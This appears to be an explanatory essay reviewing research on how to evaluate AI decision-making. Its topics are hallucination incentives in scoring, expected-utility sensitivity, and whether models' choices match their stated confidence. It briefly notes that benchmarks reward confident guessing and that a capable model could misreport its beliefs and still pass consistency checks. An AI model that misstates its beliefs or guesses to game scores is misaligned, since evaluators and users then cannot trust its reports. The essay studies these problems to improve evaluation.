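*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that ordinary tests of language models have the same flaw. *Hallucinations* are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. For example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

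If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. When a question asks for a day of the year, a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average. The guess is a good bet for the model's test score but a bad bet for a person who needs the date, because it is almost certainly wrong.

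Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 75%. In general, to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, a test should charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A 50% threshold needs a charge of 1 point and a 90% threshold needs 9. (The paper prints a charge of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. With a charge of 2, guessing would pay above about 67%.)

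Kalai and colleagues found in 2025 that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They think a few extra tests for hallucination won't help much while the main ones reward guessing. Instead, they would penalize wrong answers on the main tests and state the confidence threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model can't adjust to it, and the test favors whichever model happens to have the right level of caution.

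The arithmetic shows what these tests reward, but not how many of a model's false answers result from that reward. A single penalty is also a crude measure of the stakes, since it penalises a wrong birthday as much as a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm each mistake does, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on who is using the model and for what.

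Penalties also don't stop an overconfident model from answering. The tester can detect overconfidence by checking accuracy at each confidence threshold. If a model answers only when it is more than 75% confident, and its confidence is well founded, more than 75% of its answers should be right.

### Scoring against the available evidence

To judge a system by the evidence it had, a tester needs to know how well anyone could have done with that evidence. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define this as the *rational agent benchmark*. For each signal *v* that a decision maker might receive, find the action with the highest expected utility given that signal, and then average over the signals:

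R = E_v [ max_a E_s [ u(a, s) | v ] ]

Here *a* is an action, *s* is the true state of the world, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking *a* in *s*. On Jill's evidence, the benchmark for John's treatment is 8, which a system reaches by prescribing A.

The benchmark is easy to calculate when the odds are known. Loza and Monadjemi (2026), in *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?*, gave GPT-4o the chance of winning $100, as text or in one of several kinds of chart. Playing cost between $10 and $100. At an 80% chance and a $60 price, for instance, playing was worth 0.8 × $100 − $60 = $20 on average, so playing counted as correct. GPT-4o chose correctly 80% of the time, too cautiously 13% of the time, and too riskily 7% of the time.

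Some of these mistakes may have come from misreading the charts. When Loza and Monadjemi asked GPT-4o only for the chance of winning, its estimates were off by about 8 percentage points on average and tended to be too low. If it read a 65% chance as 59%, it would turn down a $60 bet with an expected gain of $5, even if it weighed the odds perfectly. The answer key also marks all caution as error, although on Buchak's theory it can be reasonable to refuse a bet with a positive expected value. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about current systems.

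### Scoring every decision in a game

Games with hidden information let a tester check a system's beliefs as well as its choices. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had language models play five small games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice, and scored every decision.

They first had a program calculate a near-equilibrium strategy, one that leaves neither player much to gain by playing differently. Assuming the opponent followed this strategy, they calculated from the opponent's moves how likely each possible hidden card or position was. At each decision, they asked the model for a move and, in a separate request that didn't reveal that move, how likely it thought each hidden possibility was.

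The test gives two scores. The first is the distance between the model's stated probabilities and the calculated ones. If a model puts the chance that its opponent holds the higher of two cards at 50% and the calculated figure is 80%, the distance is 0.3. The second is how often the model's move is the best response to its own stated probabilities. A model can do well on either score and badly on the other.

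The models were Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, all small and well behind the frontier. In about 1.2 million decisions, their average distances from the calculated probabilities were 0.25 to 0.29, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for treating every possibility as equally likely. But a player who never updated on the opponent's moves would have been closer than any of the models.

The models chose a best response to their own stated probabilities 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. In the games where a model usually adjusted its move to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo did slightly worse than chance.

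Sometimes a model made the same move whatever the situation, so any agreement with its stated beliefs was a coincidence. This happened in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium move varied. Kingston and colleagues withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, mostly because the game had not varied enough to test whether the model responded to it.

These patterns depended partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.2, the number of combinations with a completely fixed move fell from 16 to 5, out of the 46 they could assess. The scores for beliefs hardly changed.

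Two features of the design make low scores harder to interpret. First, the request for probabilities included an instruction to assume an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, but the request for a move didn't, so a mismatch between the two answers could reflect different assumptions about the opponent. Second, some opponents didn't play the equilibrium strategy (one always bet), so a model that correctly adjusted its beliefs to how they played would have lost marks.

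### How closely choices track expected utility

For many real decisions, nobody can calculate the right probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives the example of choosing which insurance claims to investigate. Making an answer key would mean asking experts, who are expensive and disagree with each other. Helzner instead measures how closely a system's choices conform to expected utility maximization, whatever its beliefs and values are.

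Let ηᵣ be the expected utility of option *r* according to the system's own beliefs and values, on a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. The model assumes that the system chooses option *r* with probability

P(r) = exp(αηᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(αηⱼ)

where the sum covers all the options on offer. The number α is the system's *sensitivity*. If α is 0, the system chooses at random. As α grows, the system chooses the option with the highest expected utility more and more reliably. For two options worth 0.6 and 0.5, a system with an α of 20 picks the better one 88% of the time, and one with an α of 70 picks it 99.9% of the time. With two options, this is the same model of error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for the person with the off switch.

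A tester can estimate α fairly well from a few hundred choices, but not the beliefs and values behind those choices. Suppose a system gives a claim a 50% chance of a middling result, which it values at 0.6, and otherwise expects the worst result, which it values at 0. The claim's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A second system that gives the middling result a 60% chance and values it at 0.5 also gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so both systems will treat the claim the same way. Other choices may distinguish the two systems, but often only slightly.

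One remedy is to add choices in which the tester states the probabilities, so that only the system's values are unknown. This works in principle, but in Helzner's simulation of 50 choices, replacing half of them with choices of this kind reduced the margin of error for the system's values by less than 1%.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by then. Each chose among insurance claims and among bets on urns like Ellsberg's, at five temperatures, with about 300 choices at each. Higher temperatures make output more random, so α should fall. The table shows how much it changed for each one-point rise in temperature:

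| Model | Insurance claims (90% interval) | Urn bets (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to differences in expected utility as the temperature rose in both tasks. In the urn task, its sensitivity, α, dropped from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. For two bets whose expected utilities differ by 0.02, this drop would reduce the chance of picking the better one from 90% to 74%.

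The results for Claude are inconclusive. In the insurance task, the test could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner also warns against using α to rank the models by rationality. Each model first wrote assessments of the claims or bets and then chose among them, so α reflects the assessments as well as the final choice.

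A high α shows that a system's choices fit *some* set of beliefs and values, but the system could still be wrong about every claim.

### Whether choices match stated confidence

Testers can ask a system for its probabilities instead of inferring them from its choices, but the answers might have little to do with how it decides. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to check this without knowing what the system values.

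If a stated probability sums up all of a system's information about a case, its choice shouldn't reveal anything more about the outcome. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of heart disease for many patients but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to have it more often than the others, the model's choices reflect information that the 30% estimate left out.

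The other check is whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. As a model assigns a higher probability to illness, its choices should move toward the options that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, which they ran five times each. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. It gave its probability and its choice in separate sessions so neither could influence the other.

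In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained information missing from its stated probabilities. The stronger models usually left out little. Taking the choices into account made predictions of the true diagnosis about 5% or 6% more accurate on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% more accurate for Llama. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama's fever diagnoses. The results for the other six were compatible with a consistent direction but didn't establish it.

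*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, an earlier paper by Pal and colleagues, tested whether models bet on events in the direction their stated beliefs imply, and concluded that the models' actions don't match their confidence. The 2026 results are more encouraging for strong models, but they come from simplified medical cases.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out that passing both checks shows only that a model behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the probabilities the model states. A sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

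### Training models to weigh costs and notice missing ones

Training can help when a model's choices don't follow from its stated probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) worked with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, which an organization might run on its own computers to keep its data private. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short written cases.

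In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. If the chance of dropping out is *p*, the expected penalty is 100 × (1 − *p*) for offering support and 1,000 × *p* for doing nothing. These are equal when *p* is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%, so the model should offer support if it estimates a higher risk.

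The researchers first asked for the probability without mentioning any costs. In a new session, they gave the same evidence along with the costs and asked for a probability and a decision. They varied the costs and described them in eight ways, including as an insurance policy and as a bet.

Before training, and without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just stated. The stated probabilities also moved 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain once costs appeared. The costs don't indicate whether the student will drop out, so the probability shouldn't have changed.

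The training examples paired each model's own original probability with the decision it implied. After training with written-out calculations, the three strongest models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases described in familiar ways. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of description, where three models did worse than when they had reasoned step by step without training.

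This training makes a model's decisions consistent with its risk estimates, but it does not improve those estimates. If a model puts the failing student's risk at 5%, the training examples teach it to keep that figure and withhold support, because 5% is below the threshold.

The researchers also tested whether models notice when they lack the information to decide. In half the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Untrained models that answered without written reasoning classified 11% to 43% of cases correctly. Training raised accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

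Models trained both to check for missing costs and to make decisions were worse at deciding. For five of the six models, it worked best to have one trained model check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another that specialized in deciding. This setup handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

The models only had to notice that a cost was absent and refuse to decide, whereas Ask2Decide required models to find the missing facts. Refusing isn't always the best response. Suppose the student has an 80% chance of dropping out. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 800, so support is the better bet unless unnecessary support costs more than 4,000. In one version of the case, the supposedly irrelevant detail is that the support takes about 45 minutes. A sensible adviser might infer that the missing cost is well below 4,000 and recommend the support.

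### Finding out what a system knew and believed

A tester can record the instructions a system received, the files it opened and the results of its searches. This record shows which of these facts were available to the system when it chose, but not what it had learned in training or whether it understood the facts it was given. GPT-4o, for example, had charts available but misread them. The tester can check whether a system understood a particular fact by asking about it in a separate session, as Loza and Monadjemi did with the chance of winning.

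The system's own explanation is weaker evidence. Kingston and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the real cause of its answer and may be a justification produced after the fact. They also describe work by Sobotka and colleagues (2026), who could extract information about hidden parts of a game from a model's internal activity. These internal estimates can be more accurate than the probabilities the model states, but altering them only partly changed its moves, so examining a model's internal activity may not reveal everything behind a choice.

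Testers can also estimate what a system believes by varying the stakes. Suppose a system offers the student support when the stakes justify it at any dropout risk above 17%, but not when they justify it only above 50%. The system is acting as if the risk were between those figures. If it states a risk of 80%, it is either not using that number or weighing the stakes incorrectly.

This estimate is reliable only if the system takes the costs at face value. A system that puts extra weight on wasted money would also refuse support at the higher threshold, which is the problem Helzner found in separating beliefs from values. Mentioning costs can also change the probability the tester is trying to measure, as it did in the untrained small models.

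A tester can judge whether a system took a good bet without knowing what the system believed, because whether a bet is good depends on the evidence and the stakes. The system's beliefs matter more for correcting a bad decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that asks patients too few questions. The agent may be overconfident about its diagnoses, or it may give too much weight to the burden on patients of answering, and each problem would need a different fix.
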